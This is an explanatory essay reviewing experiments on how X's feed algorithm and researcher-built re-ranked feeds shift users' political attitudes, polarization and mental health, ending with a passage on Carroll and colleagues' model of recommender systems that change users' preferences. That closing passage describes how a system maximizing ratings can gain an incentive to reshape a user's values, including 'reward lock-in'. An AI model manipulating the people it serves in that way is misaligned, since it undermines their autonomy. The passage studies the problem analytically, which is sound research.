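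The researchers also collected data on which accounts 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The effect was largest for follows of conservative activists' accounts (0.18 SD, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.32). Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

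These new accounts should also appear in the chronological feed, which only shows posts from accounts the user follows. The researchers therefore compared chronological feeds after the trial, including those of people who weren't using them. The share of posts by conservative accounts in this feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. There was no such difference before the trial. The estimate is rough (2.6 to 15.5 points) because only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and most of them had started on the algorithm.

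Gauthier and colleagues propose that switching the algorithm off had no effect because users had already followed activists it introduced them to, and they kept seeing those activists' posts afterward.

The trial supports the first half of this explanation better than the second, because nobody was randomly given the algorithm and then had it taken away. People started following conservative accounts after they switched to the algorithm, but they still had it when the trial ended. The people who lost the algorithm had chosen which accounts to follow before the trial began, and the researchers didn't observe why.

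New follows also can't easily explain the whole shift in opinion. Only 3.7% more people followed any conservative account, but 7.4% fewer viewed Zelensky positively. Some people who already followed conservatives may have followed more of them, but much of the shift probably came directly from the algorithmic feed. Opinions formed that way could last even if followed accounts didn't reinforce them.

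A better way to test whether followed accounts sustain attitudes is to remove them. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments on X, with 494 and 1,133 people. Users given incentives to unfollow highly partisan influencers felt 23.5% better about the other party than the control group, and the effect lasted at least six months. This makes the explanation more plausible. However, the experiments improved feelings about the other party, which the algorithm didn't change in either direction in the 2023 trial.

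Gauthier and colleagues argue that their explanation also fits the deactivation experiments, because leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow. They cite a fall in issue polarization in the 2018 experiment, which the 2020 trial didn't replicate, and a fall in reported net votes for Trump in the 2020 trial, which did not meet that trial's own threshold for statistical significance.

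The X study's explanation for Meta's null results is that earlier exposure to the algorithm had lasting effects. That explanation isn't needed for affective polarization, which didn't change on X even when people switched the algorithm on. But on Facebook, lasting effects could still have hidden an effect on opinions about particular policies.

### Is the difference between on and off real?

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another don't by themselves show that the two effects differ. If switching the algorithm off fully reversed the effect of switching it on, the combined index should have moved by about −0.12 SD. The estimate was +0.017 SD, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal among people who lost the algorithm.

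Gauthier and colleagues' methods include a formal test of whether the effects are equal and opposite, but their main text doesn't give the result. The published figures are enough for a rough version. The two comparisons involve different people, so their errors are nearly independent. The gap from a perfect reversal is 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD, with a standard error of about 0.049, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. The same calculation for engagement gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the apparent asymmetry in engagement could easily be chance.

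The raw averages show where the difference comes from.

| Started on | Assigned to | Republican priorities (0 to 100) | Investigations into Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8 | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological | Algorithm | 42.5 | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 43.3 | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithm | Chronological | 44.3 | 22.4% | 40.2% |

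The 626 people who started on the chronological feed and stayed there differ from the other three groups, which look much alike. We would expect this pattern if a few weeks of the algorithm were enough to change people's opinions and removing it had no effect. But we would also expect it if that group happened to contain more people with liberal opinions from the start.

The researchers can't check this directly because they asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine only in the final survey. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair on average, and the groups were balanced on party affiliation and the other characteristics measured at the start. But asking about those three topics at the start too would have made the comparison more precise.

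The p-values for the three separate attitudes are only moderately strong evidence. A strict correction for seven outcomes would require a p-value below about 0.007. The combined index meets that threshold, the result for attitudes about Ukraine roughly meets it, and the other two, with p-values near 0.02, miss it. The combined index is therefore the best evidence that opinions shifted. As with the benevolence experiments, the true effect may be smaller than the estimate.

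The result also depends on analysing people by their starting feed. The public part of the trial's registration, *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes* (Hodler, 2023), describes a comparison of the two feeds but doesn't mention that split, although other parts of the entry are hidden. Without the split, the algorithm's average effect, weighted by group size, is 0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017, or about 0.02 SD, which is well within the range of chance.

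Splitting the sample by starting feed was still sensible, since staying on a feed and switching to it are different experiences, and the researchers asked which feed people used before assigning a new one. But Philine Widmer, one of the four researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, that they hadn't expected the one-sided pattern, and called the explanation based on followed accounts their "proposed mechanism". A new trial in which researchers predicted the pattern in advance would be much stronger evidence.

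### The people who had chosen the chronological feed

Users were randomly assigned to switch feeds or not, but not to the feed they started on. Those who started on the chronological feed had left X's default. They were slightly older and more often white, more of them had degrees (63% against 56%), and they used X more for hard news. They may also have been easier to influence than the other users, which could explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect and switching it off had none.

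Gauthier and colleagues checked this by weighting participants so that those who had started on the chronological feed matched the rest on measured characteristics, and then doing the reverse. The results held in both cases. They also used those characteristics to predict who would choose the chronological feed, and found that the effects didn't depend significantly on the prediction.

Neither check can correct for traits that nobody measured. The researchers mention autonomy and a desire for control as examples. Someone who avoids algorithms on principle might react strongly when a study puts her on one, or might not yet have learned to scroll past the activists' posts. Möller rightly points out that the trial compared people who switched with similar people who didn't, so the unusual sample doesn't invalidate either estimate. But the asymmetry is a comparison between two different kinds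 of users, and randomization doesn't remove the differences between them.

These people weren't new to X either. Most had probably seen the algorithmic feed before they turned it off, so what Gauthier and colleagues call "initial exposure" was more likely renewed exposure. If the algorithm has lasting effects, some of these people would already have been affected, and the effect on a newcomer could be larger. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán notes that the trial gives no information about people new to X.

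Dropout is a smaller problem. Of the people who had to switch feeds, 22.7% left before the final survey, compared with 20.9% of those who could stay. To see how far this difference could have distorted the results, the researchers calculated Lee bounds, which remove the surplus respondents from the group that kept more people, first those with the highest answers and then those with the lowest. They concluded that dropout didn't explain their findings. As a rough guide, if the dropout gap was the same among people who started on the chronological feed and their answers followed a bell curve, the worst case would reduce the 0.12 SD effect to about 0.07.

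### Did the change last?

The trial can't show how long the shift in political attitudes would have lasted after people stopped using the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues report only one survey after the switch, at the end of the seven weeks, when participants were still being paid to use their assigned feed. Nobody whose opinions had shifted was surveyed again after going back to a chronological feed. The paper still describes the algorithm's effects on political attitudes as "persistent effects", and Nature Asia went further, announcing that they last even after the algorithm has gone.

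The evidence for persistence is the accounts people had begun to follow and the lack of change among people who lost the algorithm. That null result would occur if those people kept opinions they had formed earlier because of the algorithm, but also if the algorithm had never changed their opinions.

No direct replication has appeared. An earlier and much shorter experiment, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), gave each participant one week on each of Twitter's two feeds, in random order. The content changed a lot, but people's reported attitudes stayed largely stable. A week may be too short to change attitudes. Because everyone tried both feeds, any lasting influence from the first week could also carry over into the second. For example, someone who starts with the algorithmic feed keeps any accounts she follows that week when she switches to the chronological feed, which makes the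 two weeks look more alike.

Other researchers have confirmed the trial's findings about content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that in February 2023, right-leaning accounts appeared in Twitter's engagement feed more often than people's follows would predict. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) ran 1,120 artificial accounts on X during the 2024 election and found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. Neither study measured whether anyone's opinions changed.

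### Testing a feed from the first day

Researchers can't learn how a value-aligned feed has already affected the values of long-time users by taking it away, just as a few weeks off Facebook can't show the effects of years of use. They also have to give the feed to people who haven't had it.

New users are the best group for this because they follow few or no accounts that an earlier algorithm could have influenced them to choose. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) describes a suitable experiment that Twitter had run since June 2016. The company randomly assigned 1% of accounts to a control group and 4% to a treatment group with algorithmic recommendations. New accounts joined a group when they were created and stayed in it for as long as they existed. With a values questionnaire at sign-up and once a year afterwards, the experiment would have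 tested how years of ranking affect basic values, although people would still have left the two groups at different rates.

Followed accounts also complicate the follow-up surveys in the six-month trial proposed earlier. In the toy model with a fixed weight and a monthly pull of 0.1, Marta's concern for caring drifts back to 0.5 once the feed stops pushing. But suppose she has followed several hospice nurses she found through the feed, and their posts supply 40% of the old push. Her concern would then settle at 0.60. A survey would show a lasting change, but that change would fade if she unfollowed the nurses.

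To separate the two, researchers could save everyone's list of followed accounts in January and, when the trial ended, restore it for a random half of each group, with participants' consent. If the difference in values faded only among people with restored lists, the followed accounts were sustaining it. If it lasted equally in both halves, the people themselves had probably changed.

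## Feeds re-ranked by researchers, from ten days to six months

Gauthier and colleagues could only compare the two feeds that X already offered. No large platform has a feed that puts compassionate or respectful posts first, so researchers who want to test one have to build it. Several teams have done so with browser extensions. In the largest of these trials, thousands of people used altered feeds for months and became very slightly less hostile to the other political party. None of the trials tested whether users' basic values changed.

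### Reordering posts inside the browser

When Marta opens X on her laptop, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. Researchers can change that order without X's cooperation by using a browser extension that intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen. The extension sends the text of the posts to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and sends back a new order.

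*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that re-ranks feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. On X and Reddit, it collects about 50 posts before showing any, because it can't move a later post to the top once the user has started reading. Advertisements and posts without text keep their places. Scoring takes up to half a second. The control group's posts go through the same process, with the same delay, but come back in their original order. Otherwise, treated users might scroll less simply because their feed was slower.

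The method leaves phones untouched and can only reorder what the platform sends, so some researchers also insert posts from elsewhere.

### Ten days with more or less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used an extension to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers listed eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. A language model checked each political post for these signs, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

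In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the trial. The researchers told them to use X only in a browser and left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven days, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it added about 11 hostile posts a day to other people's feeds, which raised their exposure by 23%. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and were chosen to match the person's political side.

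The day after the trial, participants rated how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 points colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Each result alone is only just statistically significant, but they come from separate groups that moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, so the combined evidence is much stronger (p-value of about 0.003).

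The sizes of the two effects are harder to explain. If hostility toward the other party rose in proportion to exposure, removing nearly all the hostile posts should have had about four times the effect of adding a quarter more. The confidence intervals are wide enough to allow for a roughly fourfold difference. The extra posts all came from the reader's own side, so they may also have been more persuasive than the ones X would have shown.

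Some reactions were brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale. When the researchers asked the next day about emotions over the past week, they found no significant difference. The change in feelings about the other party lasted at least until that survey, which was the last one.

Piccardi and colleagues asked about personal values in their first survey, drawing partly on Schwartz's theory of 19 values, but left those questions out of the final survey, so they couldn't measure a change in basic values. The larger of their two experiments had about 360 people per group. If it had repeated the questions and the answers had correlated at 0.75 between surveys, it could have reliably detected a change of about 0.14 SD in a basic value. A change that large after one week might well have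 been value activation, but a narrow confidence interval around zero would also have been informative.

### Five new rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was much larger, with 9,386 American adults. It began as a competition in which a panel of academics judged researchers' proposals for new ways to rank social media. The trial tested three of the winning designs and two that the organisers chose themselves. From September 2024 to February 2025, the extension either re-ranked each person's feed with one of these five rankers or left it in its usual order. Each ranker had between 1,312 and 1,444 people, and the control group had about twice as many.

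Uprank Bridging is the closest of the five to a value-aligned feed. It uses Perspective, a set of text classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, to score each post and comment for compassion, respect, curiosity, reasoning, personal stories and shared interests, and sorts them by the average of the six scores. Compassion overlaps with the basic value of caring, so this feed resembles one whose designers turned up Marta's caring slider for everybody.

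Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic starts from the same average and subtracts points for manipulation and abuse:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Here "persuasion" includes fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and "toxicity" covers insults and threats. A post that argues carefully for a new hospital but calls its opponents murderers might score 0.6 for bridging, 0.8 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Its total would be 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0, so it would rank below a polite post about the weather with a bridging score of 0.1. Both bridging rankers moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

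The other three rankers brought in posts from outside the feed. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of a user's posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as news that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both the average Democrat and the average Republican would find valuable. Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets on topics the user had seen before, making up to 15% of the feed. Half of these posts came from moderate outlets, and the rest equally from outlets on the left and the right.

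The table gives each ranker's effect in standard deviations (SD), compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results with a p-value below 0.05. A negative number for experience means people reported fewer good experiences on the platforms, or more bad ones.

| Ranker | Start in 2024 | Affective polarization | Reported experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 6 September | −0.015 | −0.025 |
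| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 6 September | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 6 October (Facebook: 21 October) | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | 5 October (Facebook: 21 October) | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | 5 October (Facebook: 21 October) | −0.044* | −0.068* |

All five estimates for polarization are in the same direction, but the trial was too small to show that any ranker worked better than another, so it is unclear whether demoting toxic posts matters more than promoting compassionate ones. The Add News result is also puzzling, because users who saw more news did not become significantly better informed about it.

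### Results for all five rankers together

Stray and colleagues had planned to combine the five rankers for their main analysis. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the standard errors they report.

| Outcome | Effect in SD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |
| Reported experience on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
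| Social trust | +0.062 | 0.005 to 0.119 |
| Empathy toward the other party | +0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Support for partisan violence | +0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 |
| Belief that the other party supports violence | +0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 |

The polarization index combines warmth toward each party with how comfortable people are having friends from it. On the 100-point scale, people's average warmth toward their own party exceeded their warmth toward the other by around 40 points, and this gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo around two and a half years of growth. However, the change in the warmth gap on its own is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

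About half of the fall in the index came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. The ten-day experiment's figure of 2.1 points covers only warmth toward the other party, so it is not directly comparable with the Challenge's 1.5 points, though Stray and colleagues describe the two effects as similar. If the 1.5 points divide in the same way as the index, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 points in the Challenge.

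Social trust, measured as the belief that most people can be trusted, rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Marta could come to trust strangers more without placing any more value on helping them.

### Three outcomes out of ten

Stray and colleagues report significant effects on three of their ten primary outcomes: polarization, experience and time spent on the platforms. Social trust was a secondary outcome. A strict correction for ten outcomes would require a p-value below 0.005. The result for experience meets that threshold, but the result for polarization, at about 0.02, doesn't. The strongest evidence from the surveys is therefore that people liked the new feeds slightly less. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog, suggests that the lack of user testing may explain this, or that news about the other party is unpleasant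 to read.

The findings on time are weaker than the significant results for individual platforms suggest. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the trial's registration, defined the primary outcome as total active time on all three platforms. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, about 11 seconds, which was not significant at the 5% level. The significant changes were a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 0.20 on Reddit and a rise of 0.32 on X.

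Those platform figures also seem to describe only two of the five rankers. Stray and colleagues present them as averages for all five, but they nearly match the supplement's figures for the two bridging rankers alone. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute a day, and a simple average across all five rankers would be an increase of about 0.13 minutes instead of 0.32.

The likely cause is the statistical model for time, which compares people who are the same number of days past their start date. Most of the control group had a nominal start date in early September, so there was hardly anyone to compare with the people whose rankers began in October. The survey results come from a simpler model that doesn't have this problem.

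### A few minutes a day on a computer

Participants actively used the three platforms on their computers for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, but just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. The new ranking therefore probably covered a tenth or less of many participants' scrolling. Participants in the ten-day trial agreed to use X only in a browser and had it open in front of them for an average of 44 minutes a day, which may help explain why they changed more.

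The Challenge's small effect could therefore mean that ranking hardly matters, or that most of each participant's feed never changed. According to the blog post, a platform that adopted these rankers would see larger effects, because the rankers would reach phones and give authors a reason to write differently. Reaching phones would probably increase the effect, but changes in what authors write could increase or reduce it.

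The sample also shrank a great deal. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, about 17,000 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The survey just before the November election got 5,700 responses, but the last one, in January, got only 3,739. The researchers had allowed for up to 12,000. Treated and control participants completed the follow-up surveys at almost the same rate, so dropout probably didn't create the effect. But people who keep an unfamiliar extension on their computer for months may be unusually patient or short of money, so the results may not apply to everyone else.

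### How long were six months?

The trial's six months run from the first altered feed to the removal of the extension. By the last survey, held from 10 to 20 January, the two bridging rankers had been running for 18 to 19 weeks, and the other three for about 14 weeks on X and Reddit and 12 on Facebook.

The main estimates also include the survey from the week before the election. By then, the three later rankers had been running for about four weeks on X and Reddit and one or two weeks on Facebook. Because the estimates combine the two surveys, they can't show whether the effect on polarization was growing, stable or fading.

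Stray and colleagues nevertheless suspect that they measured "equilibrium effects", meaning that attitudes had settled at a new level. They base this on industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But how quickly people adjust their use of an app is weak evidence of how quickly their feelings about a political party change, and even weaker evidence of how quickly their basic values do. In the toy model with a monthly pull of 0.1, a shift in Marta's concern for caring reaches only a third of its final size after four months.

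The blog post goes further and calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". A platform could keep a ranking in place forever, but the researchers did not survey anyone after removing the extension, so they don't know whether the change in attitudes would last once the re-ranking stopped. If the effects did compound, that would be a reason to doubt that attitudes had already settled.

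Some of the rankers also failed around the time of surveys. The system that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes failed around 12 January, during the final survey, and users got older posts for more than two weeks. Add News stopped receiving fresh Facebook posts around the week of the pre-election survey. These failures probably made the measured effects smaller.

### Do these results contradict the Facebook trials?

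The blog post contrasts the Challenge with the 2020 election experiments, which found no significant effect on polarization. It suggests that the results differed because those experiments tested other changes, such as a chronological feed.

That may be true, but the results don't conflict. Nyhan and colleagues could only rule out effects of about 0.1 SD or more, and an effect of 0.027 SD is much smaller. The 2020 estimate for leaving Facebook was about as small. All of these trials are consistent with feeds having a small effect on how people feel about the other party. The Challenge's estimate is just precise enough to exclude zero.

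The effect may also depend on the platform. Among participants who had not used X on their computers before the trial, the estimated change in polarization was −0.015 SD and not significant. This estimate is too imprecise to show that they responded differently from the rest, but it is consistent with the new rankings working mainly on X, where strangers' political posts are common.

### Less abuse, worse mental health

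Ranking a feed for a good quality can have unexpected side effects. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, tested a browser extension that hid abusive posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. The extension used Perspective to predict what share of readers would call a text rude or disrespectful, and hid the text if that share was at least a third. For some people in the control group, it hid posts at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of removing abuse from the effect of leaving gaps in the feed.

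After six weeks, people with the filter reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression (0.15 SD, standard error 0.05). The share whose symptoms reached the cut-off for "moderate" on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no such effect. Symptoms were still worse in a second survey at 12 weeks, but the researchers treat that survey as only suggestive because they expected more people to have dropped out by then.

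Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, which may explain the result. Suppose Marta's brother writes a furious post about the mayor. With the filter, she doesn't see the insults, but she also misses what her brother is upset about. The harm was greater among people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary users, and close to zero among people who mostly used Reddit, where discussions are organised by topic. But the researchers added the loneliness questions after the first of the trial's two waves had completed its six-week survey, so the loneliness result is based on fewer people.

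The main result needs replication. The analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled. If answers to the two surveys correlated at 0.7, a trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or more, so the estimate of 0.15 SD may be too high. It is also more than twice the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook altogether in 2020. It would be surprising if hiding some rude posts hurt people that much more than losing the whole platform helped them, though leaving Facebook also removes harmful things, such as envy of other people's lives.

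The Challenge found no sign of this harm. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic left well-being almost unchanged, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.06 SD. It moved abusive posts down without deleting them, so people who kept scrolling could still find them. The Challenge measured well-being with questions about feeling cheerful and rested, while the filter trial used clinical questions about anxiety and depression. Either difference, or chance, could explain the different results.

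The filter trial also asked about political attitudes, but the researchers are saving those results for a separate paper. People with the filter were less likely to see themselves as better than others (by 0.19 SD), perhaps because they no longer saw others behaving badly. This is a change in how people judge themselves, which can happen without any change in how much they care about treating others well.

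### The trials side by side

*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a more controlled but less realistic experiment. Nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments about political and social topics on a miniature platform. Researchers then showed about 1,000 other people feeds made from those arguments, and asked about their beliefs right before and after. Readers found the arguments with the most engagement interesting and insightful, but those arguments tended to leave them with more polarized and less accurate beliefs. Promoting arguments that appealed to different groups sometimes brought people closer together, depending on the topic. Because the researchers didn't ask again later, the experiment can't show whether the changes lasted.

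The table compares these experiments with the one in which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues sorted feeds by users' own values.

| Trial | Time on the altered feed | What the ranking targeted | Main result | Basic values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days, after 3 normal days | Hostile political posts on X | About 2 points warmer or colder toward the other party | Asked only before the trial |
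| Stray and colleagues | About 12 to 19 weeks before the last survey | Bridging posts, surprising posts or news on three platforms | Polarization −0.027 SD, experience −0.038 SD | Not asked |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 6 weeks before the main survey | Abusive posts and comments on three platforms | Anxiety and depression +0.15 SD | No results reported |
| Max Planck Institute for Human Development | One viewing | Engagement, agreement across groups or accuracy on a miniature platform | Changes in beliefs that varied by topic | No results reported |
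| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | One session | The user's own values on X | People could often recognise the feed | Asked once, before the feeds |

In all the longer trials, the designers chose the goals, such as less hostility or more news. Even if designers can shift people's attitudes this way, whether it is acceptable for them to try is a separate question.

### The missing trial

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have ranked people's feeds by their own values for weeks or months and then measured those values again. *PILOT* (2025), a study of tools that let people design their own feeds, says its participants' exposure was too brief to support claims about "preference drift" and calls for a longer trial.

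The Challenge could have filled part of the gap. Its full survey covered party loyalty, violence, empathy, trust and well-being, but had nothing from Schwartz's questionnaire. If it had included that questionnaire, and people's scores at the start and end of the period had a correlation of 0.6, the 3,739 people who answered in January would have been enough to detect an average change of about 0.08 SD across all five rankers. For a single ranker such as Uprank Bridging, the smallest detectable change would have been about 0.12 SD. The extension reached little of people's scrolling, so a shift that large would have been surprising, and a null result would have been weak evidence about a feed that people used all day.

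Still, the Challenge shows that independent researchers can run a trial of roughly the size needed. The four-feed trial proposed earlier needs about 4,000 people remaining at the end to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Recruiting people for the Challenge cost more than $400,000, or over $100 for each person who answered the final survey. The researchers needed so many volunteers so quickly that they "essentially saturated" the American market for survey participants for a few weeks.

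Reaching phones may be the harder problem, and open platforms offer one solution. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that on networks such as Bluesky, outside researchers can supply the recommendation system itself instead of altering the page in a participant's browser. Several members of the Challenge team are already building GreenEarth, open-source software for running customised feeds on Bluesky and related apps. If such a feed worked in the phone app, a trial could cover most of what participants see there. But the participants would still be Bluesky users who had agreed to try a new feed, and they might differ from people who have never left X or Facebook.

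## Which of a user's values the system should serve

If a trial showed that a feed had changed its users' values, the platform would still have to decide whether to serve the old values or the new ones. Suppose a user named Nina ranks family first among her values. In January she feels she is coasting at work and asks for more ambition in her feed. By December she ranks achievement above family, visits her parents less often, and is happy with these changes.

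No study has shown that a feed can change anyone's basic values this much in a year. But suppose Nina's feed did, and a perfect experiment established that she would still put family first without it. People who accept both facts can still disagree about whether the feed should serve the values she has now or the ones she would have had otherwise.

### A model in which the user changes

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a model called a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, the actions a system can take, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for every step. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. They add a quantity, θ, for the person's state of mind, and let the system's actions change it:

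chance of the next step = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

reward for the step = R(s, a, s′; θ)

Here s is the situation, θ is the person's state of mind, a is the system's action, and s′ and θ′ are the situation and state of mind that follow. The action affects both s′ and θ′, and the reward for the same event depends on which state of mind is used to evaluate it. Since θ includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, it can change without a change in the person's basic values.

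Nina's case can be described with two states of mind and three feeds. The usual feed is the one she had before. The mixed feed adds some posts about ambition and keeps family posts near the top. The ambition feed shows almost only posts about ambition. Suppose three months on the ambition feed would permanently make achievement her top value, while the other two feeds would not change her values. The table shows how Nina would rate a month on each feed in each state of mind, out of 10, counting its effects on the rest of her life.

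| Who rates the month | Usual feed | Mixed feed | Ambition feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina with family first | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Nina with achievement first | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no course of action would get the person's highest rating in every state of mind they could reach. Nina's case is ambiguous, so the system needs a rule for which of her ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The next table applies them to Nina, assuming the system must keep one feed for the whole year.

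| Objective | Whose ratings count | Choice for Nina | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | January Nina rates every month | Mixed (72 points, against 24 for ambition) | Freezes her values, and can still push her away from them |
| Real-time reward | Nina as she is in each month | Ambition (87 against 72 for mixed) | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Myopic reward | Nina now, looking one month ahead | Mixed | Ignores later harm, and can still influence her |
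| Final reward | December Nina rates the whole year | Ambition (108 against 72 for mixed) | Rewards any change she ends up endorsing |
| Natural shifts reward | Nina as she would have been without the system | Mixed | Gives up on improving on natural drift, and can still allow unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Nina as she is in each month, if the feed leaves her natural drift unchanged | Mixed | Often permits little or nothing |
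| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has judged to be right | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every possible Nina must like the result at least as much as having no system | Mixed | Often permits only doing nothing |

ParetoUD is short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". If we treat the usual feed as having no system, the mixed feed passes because both Ninas prefer it to the usual feed. But if a year could also leave Nina burned out and tired of hearing about ambition, that version of her would prefer the usual feed, and only the usual feed would pass. Doing nothing is also the only option that passes in the example of Bob and the conspiracy videos.

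Even if we treat Nina's state of mind as one more part of the situation, someone still has to decide whether her January opinion of a month in December should count.

### Her values in January

One clear advantage of January's values is that this feed has not yet influenced them, though earlier feeds may have. But suppose Nina starts to lead a team in April and discovers that she is good at it and loves it. A system tied to her January values would keep putting family posts first, and would have an incentive to change her values back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would encourage those patterns even if he would soon have questioned them himself. Retraining the system on new answers may not help, because a user it has kept in his old views will repeat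 them.

Serving Nina's January values also doesn't guarantee that she keeps them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The best policy by his initial ratings is to push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes. The objective scores what happens to Derek by his old values but does nothing to preserve them.

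Nina's January values are also unclear. She asked for more ambition, which is a preference about posts, and she put family first, which is a basic value. A platform that had only her slider setting could take her request as a reason to choose the ambition feed.

### Her values month by month

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that two common approaches to alignment fail to account for changes in the user or in society. Some systems adopt a fixed set of values, and others adopt whatever preferences they currently infer from the user.

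For Nina, following her current values favours the ambition feed if the system plans far enough ahead. That feed earns 2 points a month for the first three months and 9 a month after that, so its total overtakes the mixed feed's after seven months. A system that planned only six months ahead would choose the mixed feed (36 points against 33). Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for cases with two states of mind and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average rating after the change exceeds the best average available without it, a system that adds up ratings as they come and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

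Planning only one step ahead removes this incentive but not every kind of influence. Such a system will still choose clickbait, because users rate it well at first and are disillusioned later.

One argument for this target is that 87 is more than 72, and the person living through a month is the right judge of it. But adding the ratings only makes sense if a 9 from one version of Nina means as much as a 9 from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. It also gives each version a reason to exaggerate. January Nina could block the ambition feed by rating it −100 a month, and December Nina could respond by rating it 1,000.

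### Her values in December

The argument for serving December's values is that people often know more in hindsight. By December, Nina knows what an ambitious life is like, which she could only guess at in January. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein used a similar standard for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing options, when they asked whether people would judge themselves better off afterwards.

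Being glad afterwards can be weak evidence, though. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that the standard gives no single answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. Nina would also have been content in December if she had spent the year on the mixed feed.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) retells an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, there is no risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love that particular child so much that she is glad she went ahead, but her later gladness is a bad reason not to wait.

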